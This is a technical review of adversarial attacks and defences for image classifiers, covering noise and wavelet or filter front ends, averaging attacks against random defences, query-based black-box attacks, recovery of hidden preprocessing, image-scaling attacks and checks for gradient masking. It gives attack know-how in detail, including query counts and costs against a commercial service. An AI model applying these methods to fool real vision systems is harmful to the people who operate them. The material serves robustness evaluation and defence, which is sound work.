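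### Scattering and Gabor filters with noise

Su and Kempe compared noise behind two fixed front ends, the scattering transform and VOneBlock's Gabor filters. The back end came from a small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels, whose first layer the front end replaced. They trained each version three times on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at ℓ∞ 8/255, using PGD with 20 steps of size 2/255 and 10 draws per step. They also ran AutoAttack in its "rand" version, which averages gradients too. All the figures are percentages:

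| Front end and noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scattering, standard deviation 0.1 | 56.27 | 20.74 | 39.75 |
| Scattering, standard deviation 0.15 | 50.83 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
| Scattering, standard deviation 0.2 | 46.12 | 24.84 | 39.88 |
| Scattering, standard deviation 0.35 | 36.02 | 22.98 | 33.52 |
| VOneBlock, no noise | 64.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
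| VOneBlock, standard deviation 0.35 | 63.01 | 0.01 | 7.22 |
| VOneBlock, "neuronal" noise | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| Random filters, "neuronal" noise | 68.26 | 0.07 | 11.26 |
| No front end, adversarial training | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

Neither filter bank provided useful protection without noise. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.2 after the scattering transform raised accuracy under PGD by about 25 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 30. VOneBlock did much worse, with a best PGD accuracy of 9.47%, slightly below the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every picture the same label.

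Su and Kempe conclude that VOneBlock needs noise that imitates the way a neuron's variability grows with its activity. Their settings suggest a simpler explanation, that the neuronal noise was larger. For a filter output z, the neuronal noise has variance (0.35z + 0.07)/0.35², so its standard deviation is 0.76 when z is 0 and 1.85 when z is 1. The strongest uniform noise they tried behind VOneBlock had a standard deviation of 0.35. That noise lowered clean accuracy by about one point for VOneBlock but by 40 for the scattering network, which also suggests that it was too weak a disturbance for VOneBlock. A fair comparison would match the noise to the size of each front end's output.

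The noise may also have been too weak to matter in the random-filter row, which Su and Kempe used as evidence that noise alone gives no robustness. Without noise, that network reached 68.66% accuracy on clean pictures, only 0.4 points more than with it.

### Why AutoAttack scored above PGD

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so when two attacks disagree, the lower figure is closer to the truth. AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so it should give a lower figure than basic PGD. It did so for the adversarially trained network and for both noise-free front ends in the table. But with noise of 0.2 behind the scattering transform, accuracy was 15 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. This means that on at least 15% of images, PGD succeeded and AutoAttack failed, so AutoAttack was not finding the worst case.

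This affects how the defence ranks. Noisy scattering beats adversarial training under AutoAttack (39.88% to 26.18%) but loses under PGD (24.84% to 31.49%). Its clean accuracy is also 12 points lower.

Even 24.84% is only an upper bound. It comes from an attack with one loss function, 20 steps and 10 draws, on a network whose noise had defeated a standard attack suite. More steps, more draws or a better loss function could reduce it.

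In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) explain part of AutoAttack's failure. To save time, AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture as soon as the label is wrong. Suppose an altered picture gets a wrong label in 30% of random draws. An attack that checks the label after each of ten steps has a 97% chance of getting a wrong label at least once and stopping there. When the tester runs the classifier on that picture again, the label is right 70% of the time. Against a random defence, the attacker should keep going until the classifier mislabels the picture on nearly every draw.

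Some classifiers put each picture through several random transforms, such as noise, blur, rotation and colour changes. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, plain PGD with EOT reduced the accuracy of such classifiers to 33.83%, while AutoAttack with ten draws reduced it to 61.13%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the "rand" version of AutoAttack that Su and Kempe used reduced accuracy only from 89.04% to 88.62%, at a budget of 16/255.

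### VOneNet and its successor

Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneBlock in 2020, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They had observed that networks were harder to attack when a hidden layer more closely resembled the primary visual cortex of primates, so they built such a layer by hand and placed it before standard classifiers, calling the result a VOneNet. They claimed that VOneNets could be as robust as adversarially trained networks. Su and Kempe attribute this favourable comparison to an attack budget of half a grey level, one sixteenth of the standard 8/255.

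Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, build on VOneBlock by placing before it a second fixed block modelled on the retina and the part of the brain that relays its signals. This block adjusts the image for average brightness, subtracts a wide blur from a narrow one to pick out small spots, divides each response by the local contrast, and then adds noise. Piper and colleagues chose the settings to match recordings from primates, not to improve classification. They call the combination an Early Vision Network.

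They trained ResNet50 behind these blocks on ImageNet and attacked 5,000 pictures with 16 steps of PGD and 32 draws per step, or 512 gradient computations per picture. Accuracy in percent was:

| ℓ∞ budget | ResNet50 | With VOneBlock | With both blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.4 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| 1/1020 | 24.1 | 62.0 | 60.4 |
| 1/255 | 0.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

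The gain is large when the attacker can change each value by a quarter of a grey level or one full level. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, the gain almost disappears. The new block did not improve on VOneBlock at any ℓ∞ budget. It helped somewhat against large ℓ2 perturbations (8.7% versus 4.6% at a length of 1.2).

Averaging over budgets hides this pattern. Over twelve attacks in three norms, the Early Vision Network averaged 25.9% accuracy, VOneNet 26.6% and an adversarially trained ResNet50 31.5%. Most of the two front ends' average accuracy came from the smallest budgets. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images more than the front ends did, to 62.4%.

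Piper and colleagues attacked VOneNets more carefully than earlier tests had, using 32 noise draws instead of 10. They also checked whether 32 were enough by raising the number to 128 for 500 pictures at 1/255, and accuracy fell only marginally. Quadrupling the draws halves the averaging error, so this error probably explains little of the 29% at that budget. The check does not cover longer attacks or other loss functions.

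### Gaussian noise with bilateral filters

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) adds noise first and then filters the image. The noise is Gaussian, with a variance of 0.032 for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, or a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels. A bilateral filter is then applied at least ten times. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close in position and similar in value, so it smooths flat regions and keeps strong edges.

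Stalder and colleagues argue in their theory that noise and filtering work against adversarial regions of different shapes. If the misclassified pictures near x form thin threads, random noise will usually move an attacked picture off its thread. Noise is less effective when they form a thick cluster, but a filter that pulls pictures back towards natural ones may move the attacked picture out of it. The argument assumes that the filter leaves clean pictures unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that no real filter satisfies the first assumption.

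They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, at an ε of 0.03, or about 8/255. The last row is an adversarially trained network without noise. All the figures are percentages:

| Defence | Clean | PGD without EOT, 10 steps | PGD with EOT, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filters | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
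| Noise, then filters | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |
| Filters, then noise | 67.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0 | 48.1 | 40.3 |

Filters alone gave almost no benefit, and noise alone lost half its apparent benefit under EOT. The combination fell from 36.5% to 18.9%, which is still more than the sum of the two separate gains. Averaging over the noise does not explain the whole fall, because the EOT attack also ran five times as many steps. The adversarially trained network, which has no noise to average, lost 7.8 points between the same two attacks.

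The EOT attack used only two draws per step. Averaging two draws leaves 71% of the error of a single draw, compared with 18% for the 32 draws that Piper and colleagues used, so 18.9% is a loose upper bound. Raising the number of filters from 10 to 50 at test time, without retraining, lifted the figure to 30.8%. This result needs the same caution as results for the 50 rounds of JPEG that Räber and colleagues attacked, because the 50 filters are also applied in a row. An attack through only a few of the filters would be a useful check.

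In their headline result, Stalder and colleagues combine the front end with adversarial training on a large residual network. They report 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, against 73.71% for the previous best model in their comparison. AutoAttack with EOT, which accounts for the noise, reduced their figure to 73.00%, eliminating the lead. Their clean accuracy was also lower, at 90.12% against 93.68%. However, they used far less training data and a smaller network than that model, which may be the more lasting advantage.

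Comparisons on the same architecture and training schedule are more favourable to the front end. Adding it raised a medium-sized network's accuracy from 64.40% to 73.08% under standard AutoAttack and to 70.9% under AutoAttack with EOT. The 6.5-point gain with EOT is substantial, but Sitawarin and colleagues found AutoAttack unreliable against random defences even with EOT.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that leaves out the noise and differentiates through the filters alone. They reason that zero-mean noise averages out, so the filtered picture equals the average output of the front end. This would be true of a linear filter, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, so noise changes the weights and the average output differs from the filtered clean picture. The attack ran for only ten steps. At the standard budget, the front end raised accuracy by at least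 5.5 points under every attack in that set of tests. At larger budgets, the gain was much smaller under this attack than under the others, and they suspect that the bilateral filters mask gradients there.

### Better attacks on random defences

The strongest evidence that EOT can fall short comes from the random-transform classifiers of Sitawarin and colleagues. They first tuned the defence to be as robust as possible, then improved the attack. On Imagenette at 16/255, PGD with ten draws per step left 70.79% accuracy and the improved attack left 6.34%. It differs from plain EOT in three ways:

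- **It averages the scores before computing the loss.** Plain EOT computes the cross-entropy of each draw and averages the results. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when the network is confident and right, so a few uncertain draws dominate the average. The improved attack averages the class scores over all draws and maximises the highest wrong score minus the true one, which gave gradients with a lower variance.
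- **It favours the gradient that passes through skip connections.** These are the shortcuts by which a residual network carries a signal past a group of layers. Halving the gradient from the layers themselves made the draws agree better.
- **It keeps a running sum of past steps.** This is momentum, and it averages over time as well as over draws. If the picture barely moves between steps, a sum that keeps 90% of its value at each step has about the same relative error as a plain average of 19 steps.

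Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. The full attack's results levelled off only after more than a thousand steps. At ten draws per step, that is over 10,000 gradient computations per picture, compared with 200 in Su and Kempe's test and 100 in Stalder and colleagues'.

The lesson may not fully apply to simple Gaussian noise, which varies much less than a random sequence of rotations, blurs and colour changes. On CIFAR-10, the improved attack lowered accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%. But the EOT figure alone is not enough to tell whether a defence behaves like the CIFAR-10 case or the Imagenette one.

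Noise can also interfere with adversarial training, since the training attack relies on the same unreliable gradients. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random defence on 50-step attacks, it reached 41.30% on CIFAR-10, below the 45.30% of an ordinary adversarially trained network. On Imagenette it reached 8.68%, compared with 37.10% for the ordinary adversarially trained network.

### What noise gives once the attacker has averaged it out

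Gao and colleagues argue that much of the apparent robustness consists of errors that the noise itself causes. Their example has one feature x, drawn from a bell curve centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation 1. The best classifier takes the sign of x. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts the feature as well as blurring it. Write Φ for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. An attacker who can move x by ε leaves the undefended classifier with accuracy Φ(1 − ε). After retraining has corrected for the shift, the noisy classifier has accuracy Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)). With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the four stages of the example give:

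| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct labels that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when noise is added and falls again as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack falls with the noise, recovers with retraining and voting, and never exceeds that of the undefended classifier. Su and Kempe's scattering results show part of the same pattern. Raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.35 lowered accuracy under PGD from 24.84% to 22.98% but increased its ratio to clean accuracy from 54% to 64%.

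Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transforms to each Imagenette picture. Retraining the classifier on transformed pictures raised its clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise also gave much less protection after retraining, though it still gave some. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from the defences they broke that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it.

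The one-feature example leaves out a benefit of training on noisy inputs. Its undefended classifier is already the best possible one, so noise cannot improve it, but an ordinary network often has boundaries far closer to its training pictures than they need to be, and noise training can push them away. Tests without an attacker confirm that noise training changes the classifier. On pictures corrupted with random noise, ResNet50 scored 29.2% and the Early Vision Network 38.4% in tests by Piper and colleagues. Stalder and colleagues found that noise training raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures from 31.9% to 61.3%. These gains cannot come from confusing an attacker, but robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to a chosen perturbation.

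Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against adversarially chosen perturbations that does not depend on any particular attack. It takes a vote of the classifier's predictions over many draws of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability p > ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the winning label, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The guarantee also holds when the noise is added after fixed filters, provided that the filters never increase the ℓ2 distance between two images.

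With σ = 0.2, guaranteeing a label at the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires the classifier to give that label in at least 99.4% of noise draws. Covering every perturbation within ℓ∞ 8/255 would require a guarantee up to an ℓ2 length of 1.74, or 8.7 standard deviations of the noise, which no practical number of draws could confirm. More noise would extend the guarantee, but the scattering network already labelled fewer than half of the clean pictures correctly at σ = 0.2.

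A control that needs less compute is to train the network with noise, switch the noise off and attack the resulting deterministic classifier with ordinary PGD and AutoAttack. Any accuracy that remains is not due to random gradients. If accuracy falls sharply, the attacker can run the adversarial images from that test through the noisy classifier to see whether noise at test time restores the correct labels or only makes adversarial images harder to find.

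## Attacking when the filters are not disclosed

A company that offers a classifier over the internet can keep its filters and weights private and return only scores or labels. An attacker can still build a copy of the system and attack that, or query the real system and learn from its answers.

### Attacks that never see the filters

A transfer attack works through a copy:

1. Send pictures to the system and record its answers.
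2. Train a substitute network to give the same answers.
3. Run PGD on the substitute, whose gradients the attacker can compute.
4. Submit the resulting pictures to the real system.

A substitute model imitates the filters and classifier together, so the attacker does not need to separate them. Success depends on the substitute and the target making similar mistakes. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) attacked a commercial image-labelling service run by Tencent. Perturbations transferred to the service when they were made on an adversarially trained network, but not when they were made on an ordinary one.

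A query attack works on the real system and does not require knowledge of the filters. If the system returns scores, the attacker can track the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest other score. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the attacker alters the picture within the budget, keeps the alteration if the margin falls, and stops when the margin drops below zero. For example, if the original label "cat" scores 0.70 and the next highest label, "dog", scores 0.20, the margin is 0.50, and the attacker keeps an alteration that lowers it to 0.47.

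If the system returns only labels, the attacker learns the sign of the margin and nothing else. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with a heavily altered picture that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by estimating a gradient direction. Their attack finds a picture x on the boundary between right and wrong labels, adds B small random patterns αu_b, and computes

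ĝ = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + αu_b) u_b,

where φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a right one. The average points roughly in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attack takes a step that way, returns to the boundary and repeats.

### How an unknown transform wastes queries

An attacker learns from random patterns only if they reach the back end. Suppose a front end shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side by keeping less than 5% of the pixels and discarding the rest. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the perturbation over every pixel, so its ℓ2 norm has to be about 1,024/224 = 4.6 times as large as that of a perturbation confined to the kept pixels to have the same effect.

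Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much resizing pictures before classification weakens an attack. With 5,000 queries per picture, HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.6 from the original on a bare ResNet-18, and 16.5 when the pictures were resized first. Their headline sevenfold loss is for the attack's default settings, before tuning. Extra queries did not close the gap, because the results levelled off after about 10,000.

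A plain wavelet front end passes every perturbation on to the back end, so an attacker wastes no queries on changes that the preprocessing removes. A query attacker can treat the whole system as an ordinary classifier, and hiding the filters makes little difference. Secrecy matters more for front ends that discard information by thresholding, rounding, compressing or resizing.

Randomness hinders label-only attacks more than a fixed filter does. *Closing the Gap* (2023) explains that these attacks assume the same picture always gets the same label.

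### Identifying the preprocessing

Sitawarin and colleagues recover a hidden transform by guessing and checking:

1. Take two pictures with different labels. Build a mixture that takes each pixel at random from one or the other, ask for its label, and let it replace the picture that shares that label. Repeat until the two pictures differ in one pixel, then halve that difference until they are one grey level apart. This takes about 40 queries.
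2. Guess the transform, for example "keeps every fourth pixel".
3. Offline, alter both pictures at random, but accept only alterations that leave the output of the guessed transform unchanged. For this guess, those are alterations to the pixels it would drop.
4. Submit both altered pictures. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, so both labels stay the same. If the guess is wrong, some alterations get through. The pair lies so close to the boundary that at least one label will probably flip.
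5. Repeat with new alterations until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of surviving, or move on to the next guess.

They tried this on publicly hosted ImageNet models, ten for each experiment:

| What the attacker has to find | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing to one of seven common sizes, by one of two methods | 49 |
| Size of a central crop | 52 |
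| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |

An attacker can identify the amount of cropping in few queries by binary search, because a guess that removes too little never changes a label. If the system applies several transforms in a row, the attacker identifies the first while treating the rest as part of the classifier, then moves on to the next.

The method fails if the true transform is not on the attacker's list. The list would probably include a thresholding front end built from a textbook wavelet, since fifty standard wavelets at four depths give only 200 combinations to try, and a binary search might find the threshold. Filters the defender designed would be harder to guess, so the attacker would need a substitute network or an attack that ignores the transform.

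### Attacking with that knowledge

Cropping and resizing are easy to bypass. The attacker shrinks the picture first and submits the small version, which the system's own resizing leaves alone, so any query attack can work at the small size. The last step is to find the smallest change to the full-size picture that shrinks to the adversarial small one. If the matrix M describes the resizing, that change is

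δ = M⁺(x_adv − x_small),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. When the resizing keeps single pixels, this amounts to writing the new values into the pixels that it keeps.

Rounding and JPEG need a different method because their outputs lie on a coarse grid. Before sending each random query, the attacker applies the known transform to it to see which part of the pattern survives, then averages only the surviving parts. The attacker then backpropagates the resulting gradient through a smooth version of the transform, as in a white-box attack.

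The table gives the average ℓ2 distances that Sitawarin and colleagues found with HopSkipJumpAttack. A shorter distance means a stronger attack.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-pixel resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
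| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compressor | 25.1 | 15.8 |

JPEG looked like a good defence when the attacker ignored it, but when the attacker knew about it, the distance needed to fool the classifier was less than half that for the network without preprocessing. An attacker who knew about the learned compressor reduced the distance by only 37%. However, compressing an image twice with this compressor gives a different result from compressing it once, which breaks an assumption of the attack, so the remaining distance may be due more to a weak attack than to real protection.

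All these attacks used 5,000 queries per picture. Identifying the transform adds between 1% and 13% to the number of queries for the first picture and none for later ones.

Hiding a fixed rule at the output has a similar weakness. A defence called AAA leaves the label unchanged but alters the scores, so that the margin often seems to grow when it is shrinking. Fu and colleagues did not need to work out the rule to attack it. They switched between seeking smaller and larger margins whenever progress stalled, which reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

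### Image-scaling attacks

Resizing is the most widely used fixed preprocessing step, and it is rarely secret. Most classifiers accept only one input size, so software first shrinks each picture, usually with a routine from a public library. An image-scaling attack makes a picture that shows, for example, a cat at full size and a dog after shrinking. The network receives a picture of a dog and correctly classifies it as one. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) therefore notes that the attack would succeed even if networks were robust to adversarial examples.

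*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to pixels that a resizing routine skips or gives little weight. For each output pixel, the routine takes a weighted average over a window σ pixels wide, then moves the window along by the shrinking factor β. If σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between the windows, and the routine reads at most (σ/β)² of the picture. At β = 4, nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) reads one pixel in 16, and bilinear scaling with a fixed window (σ = 2) reads at most one in four.

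Suppose a routine shrinks a row of eight pixels, all at 100, by keeping only the first and the fifth. An attacker who sets those two to 0 changes the output to 0, 0 while leaving the other six pixels untouched. A routine that averaged each group of four would return 75, 75. The weakness is aliasing, caused by the same subsampling without enough blur that makes labels unstable under small shifts.

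To close the gap, the window has to widen with the shrinking factor and weight its pixels evenly. Area scaling does both because it averages every pixel in a β by β block. In the library versions Quiring and colleagues examined, Pillow also widened its windows for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos scaling, while OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for bilinear and bicubic.

Thirty-six people viewed attack images in a user study. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling factor exceeded five, but they always spotted them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. Attacks designed for area scaling still produced the target label every time, but they overwrote so much of the picture that the hidden image was visible. Area scaling loses some sharpness and requires extra computation.

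Changing the routine can mean retraining the network, so Quiring and colleagues also proposed a repair that keeps the routine but replaces each pixel it reads with the median of the neighbouring pixels. This stops an attacker from hiding a whole picture, but Gao and colleagues found that it still lets small perturbations through. An attacker can shift a median slightly by changing only the few pixels whose values lie between the old median and the new one. Replacing each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour withstood these perturbations, because on average it weights all pixels evenly.

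They measured how much a query attacker gains from the resizing. With 20,000 label-only queries against a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 53% of pictures at the network's own size of 224 pixels. It succeeded on 90% when it started from 672-pixel pictures and exploited the resizing, and on 67% with the median repair in place. Much of this gain comes from their measure, which divides the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the shrinking factor of three. The median perturbation on this measure fell about threefold, from 0.94 to 0.28. When OpenCV's bilinear routine shrinks a picture by an odd whole-number factor, it effectively keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. The attacker therefore makes roughly the same changes to the same number of pixels, but in a picture with nine times as many pixels. The measure is still reasonable, since sparse changes are harder to see.

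The weakness also exists in a commercial product, Tencent's service. Earlier researchers had identified the service's resizing routine, and exploiting it raised the attack's success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%. Each picture took 3,000 queries and cost $1.18.

### A wavelet filter for black-box models

*Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) presents a wavelet front end for this setting. The defender has neither the classifier's weights nor its training data. The "wavelet noise remover" applies a two-level decimated transform, keeps all the smooth coefficients and the largest 16% of the detail coefficients, and rebuilds the image. A trained network, the regenerator, then restores some of the lost detail.

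The classifier was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and the attacker ran PGD on a substitute with either a smaller version of AlexNet or AlexNet itself as its architecture. Accuracy in percent was:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, smaller substitute | PGD, AlexNet substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58 | 4.53 | 2.19 |
| Wavelet noise remover | 77.92 | 24.55 | 14.04 |
| Noise remover and regenerator | 73.77 | 42.71 | 31.72 |

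Nearly half of the gain that produced the best figure, 42.71%, came from the regenerator, which is not a fixed filter. Tuning the wavelet step alone could not replace the regenerator. Keeping only 4% of the detail coefficients raised accuracy against the AlexNet substitute to just 16.03% and lowered clean accuracy to 59.14%.

Nayak and colleagues assumed an attacker who uses queries to copy the defended system, including its front end, and then transfers attacks from the copy. This is a fairer test than one where the attacker ignores the defence, but the attacker never uses the real defence's gradient or refines an image by querying the real system. The result also depends on the quality of the copy, since the defence did 11 points worse when the copy's architecture was a better match. An attacker who guessed that the front end was a wavelet threshold could build one into the copy and might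 do better.

### Cheap attacks with image filters

Some attacks need no queries and almost no computation. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, filter a picture with a single 3 by 3 convolution and add the result to the picture. Depending on the network, this changed the label of 30% to 80% of pictures. They trained the filter with white-box access to one model and found that it transferred well to others. A simpler version adds or subtracts a multiple of the picture's edges, found with the Sobel filter, and needs no model.

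The perturbations can be much larger than the usual budgets. Warnecke and Rieck kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which allows a typical change of about 25 grey levels, compared with a maximum of 8 under the standard CIFAR-10 budget. They tested the attack on ordinary networks, and a wavelet threshold might weaken it. Judging by its published weights, one trained filter responds about 60 times as strongly to a fine checkerboard as to a flat area, so it mostly alters the finest detail, which a denoiser removes first. An attacker could respond by training a new filter with a likely preprocessing defence in place.

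### What secrecy buys

Hiding a front end that discards information makes a query attack less effective until the attacker identifies the transform. Even the 632-query search would cost about 25 cents at Tencent's price per query. Treated as a secret key, a choice among 600 transforms has about nine bits, while modern cryptographic keys have 128 or more. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that security systems log queries and can slow down or cut off a suspicious user, so every query adds to the attacker's risk. But those limits work just as well when the filters are public.

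Once the attacker knows the filters, they can use that knowledge on every picture until the defender has retrained the back end behind new ones. Even new filters may not stop transfer attacks, since perturbations made on one neural network also fooled the classifiers with hand-designed features that Hsain and colleagues tested. A defender could keep several back ends in reserve, each trained behind different filters, but each one requires a full training run, while the attacker may need only a few hundred queries to identify its filters.

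## Checking a claimed robustness figure

Apart from sampling error, a published robust accuracy can be too high but never too low. The checks below can reveal signs that the attack missed adversarial images. The first five need only new attacks on the finished system, and the last two require training another network.

1. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey picture one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. A higher figure means the attack is failing. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had reported nearly 40% at this budget, and its designers had cited the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking.

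2. Run a query attack. It has less information than a gradient attack, so the gradient attack should leave the lower accuracy. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, measured 53% under ordinary PGD and 62% under a version that estimates gradients from queries. The opposite order is a sign of gradient masking. A defence that uses randomness can pass this check too easily, because randomness weakens query attacks.

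3. Run a stronger suite, such as AutoAttack. If it reports higher accuracy than PGD, the suite is failing, as it did on the noisy scattering network that scored 39.88% under AutoAttack and 24.84% under PGD. The figure to publish is the share of pictures that survive every attack, which cannot exceed the lowest single result.

4. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. One ensemble defence reported 48% at an ε of 0.01 after ten steps of size ε/10, which can only just carry a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26%. With 250 steps they got 10%, and with three attempts per picture 7%. Adding more steps changed nothing, but a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, eventually reached 0%. A figure that keeps falling is therefore too high, and one that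 has levelled off may still be.

5. Attack the back end alone, then put the resulting pictures through the whole system. If they do more damage than pictures made by attacking the whole system, the front end is masking gradients. In one of the systems that Boytsov and colleagues tested, accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks on the whole and 15.2% on pictures made for the back end. This check needs a front end that outputs a picture. With a linear wavelet transform, converting the back end's gradient into pixels is the same as attacking the whole system.

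6. Replace the designed filters with random ones of the same number, size and output strength, and retrain. If the random filters do as well, the design does not explain the result. Attacking the parts separately can also show where the robustness comes from. ME-Net, which drops pixels at random and fills them in again, kept 15% accuracy under an attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Its back end kept about 10% even without the preprocessing, so much of the remaining robustness probably came from training on damaged pictures.

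7. Train the same back end adversarially at the same budget, and show its accuracy beside the claim. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32%, while adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same architecture. The preprocessing had made the network less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak. A few points gained on pictures made for another network, as in *WaveCNet*, cannot replace this comparison.

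### A front end that withstood PGD

Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of several standard classifiers. The network is trained, so it is not a fixed front end. It is a stack of convolutions with a shortcut from input to output, a design that normally helps gradients flow, and it has no rounding or randomness that would obviously obstruct an attack.

They froze the classifier and trained only the front end, on adversarial pictures, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of about one millionth. The front end barely altered the pictures. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the accuracies in percent were:

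| System | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | PGD from queries | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | – | 1 | 3 | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Three ResNet-18s, one chosen at random | 92 | 2 | – | 76 | 66 | – |
| Three with front ends, one chosen at random | 91 | 89 | – | 74 | 64 | 3 |

PGD lowered accuracy by only three percentage points with 50 steps from five starting points, a test that would count as thorough in many papers. BPDA, which here uses the back end's gradient as if the front end were absent, fooled the classifier on every image in ten steps. The recipe also worked every time on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with transformers.

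Inspecting the gradients would not have revealed the problem. None were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01 in size. The extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than usual, which is easy to overlook. The budget check was more informative, because accuracy stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the picture with any other.

Adversarial training can cause this kind of masking because a network can lower its loss on the training attack by making its gradient misleading. Catastrophic overfitting, the collapse in robustness seen after training on single-step attacks, is a similar failure. Training can't change a fixed front end in this way, but it can change the weights of the back end.

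The full standard version of AutoAttack would have revealed the single network's weakness, because it includes the Square attack. A tester who ran only the gradient attacks would have reported 75%.

### Why random choice defeated the Square attack

The Square attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the classifier's score gets worse. This comparison is reliable only if the same classifier processes both queries. Suppose each query goes to one of three networks at random, and the networks give the true class leads of 2, 3 and 4 on the same picture. If the first query reaches the network with the lead of 2, the attack will keep a change only if it measures a lead below 2. A change that lowers every lead by 0.1 passes this test only if the next query reaches the same network, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the attack measures a lead of 2.9 or 3.9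 and discards the change.

The table shows that random choice alone was enough to cause this, raising accuracy under Square from 1% to 76% without any front end. PGD still reduced that ensemble to 2%, because networks with the same architecture share many adversarial examples. Adding the front ends blocked PGD as well. AutoAttack's averaged gradient attacks, followed by Square, then left the system with 70% accuracy, while BPDA reduced it to 3%.

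The overestimate was even larger when the back ends had first been given mild adversarial training. An ensemble of these models had 90.8% accuracy under the same combination of attacks, but adversarial images crafted against the back ends alone reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

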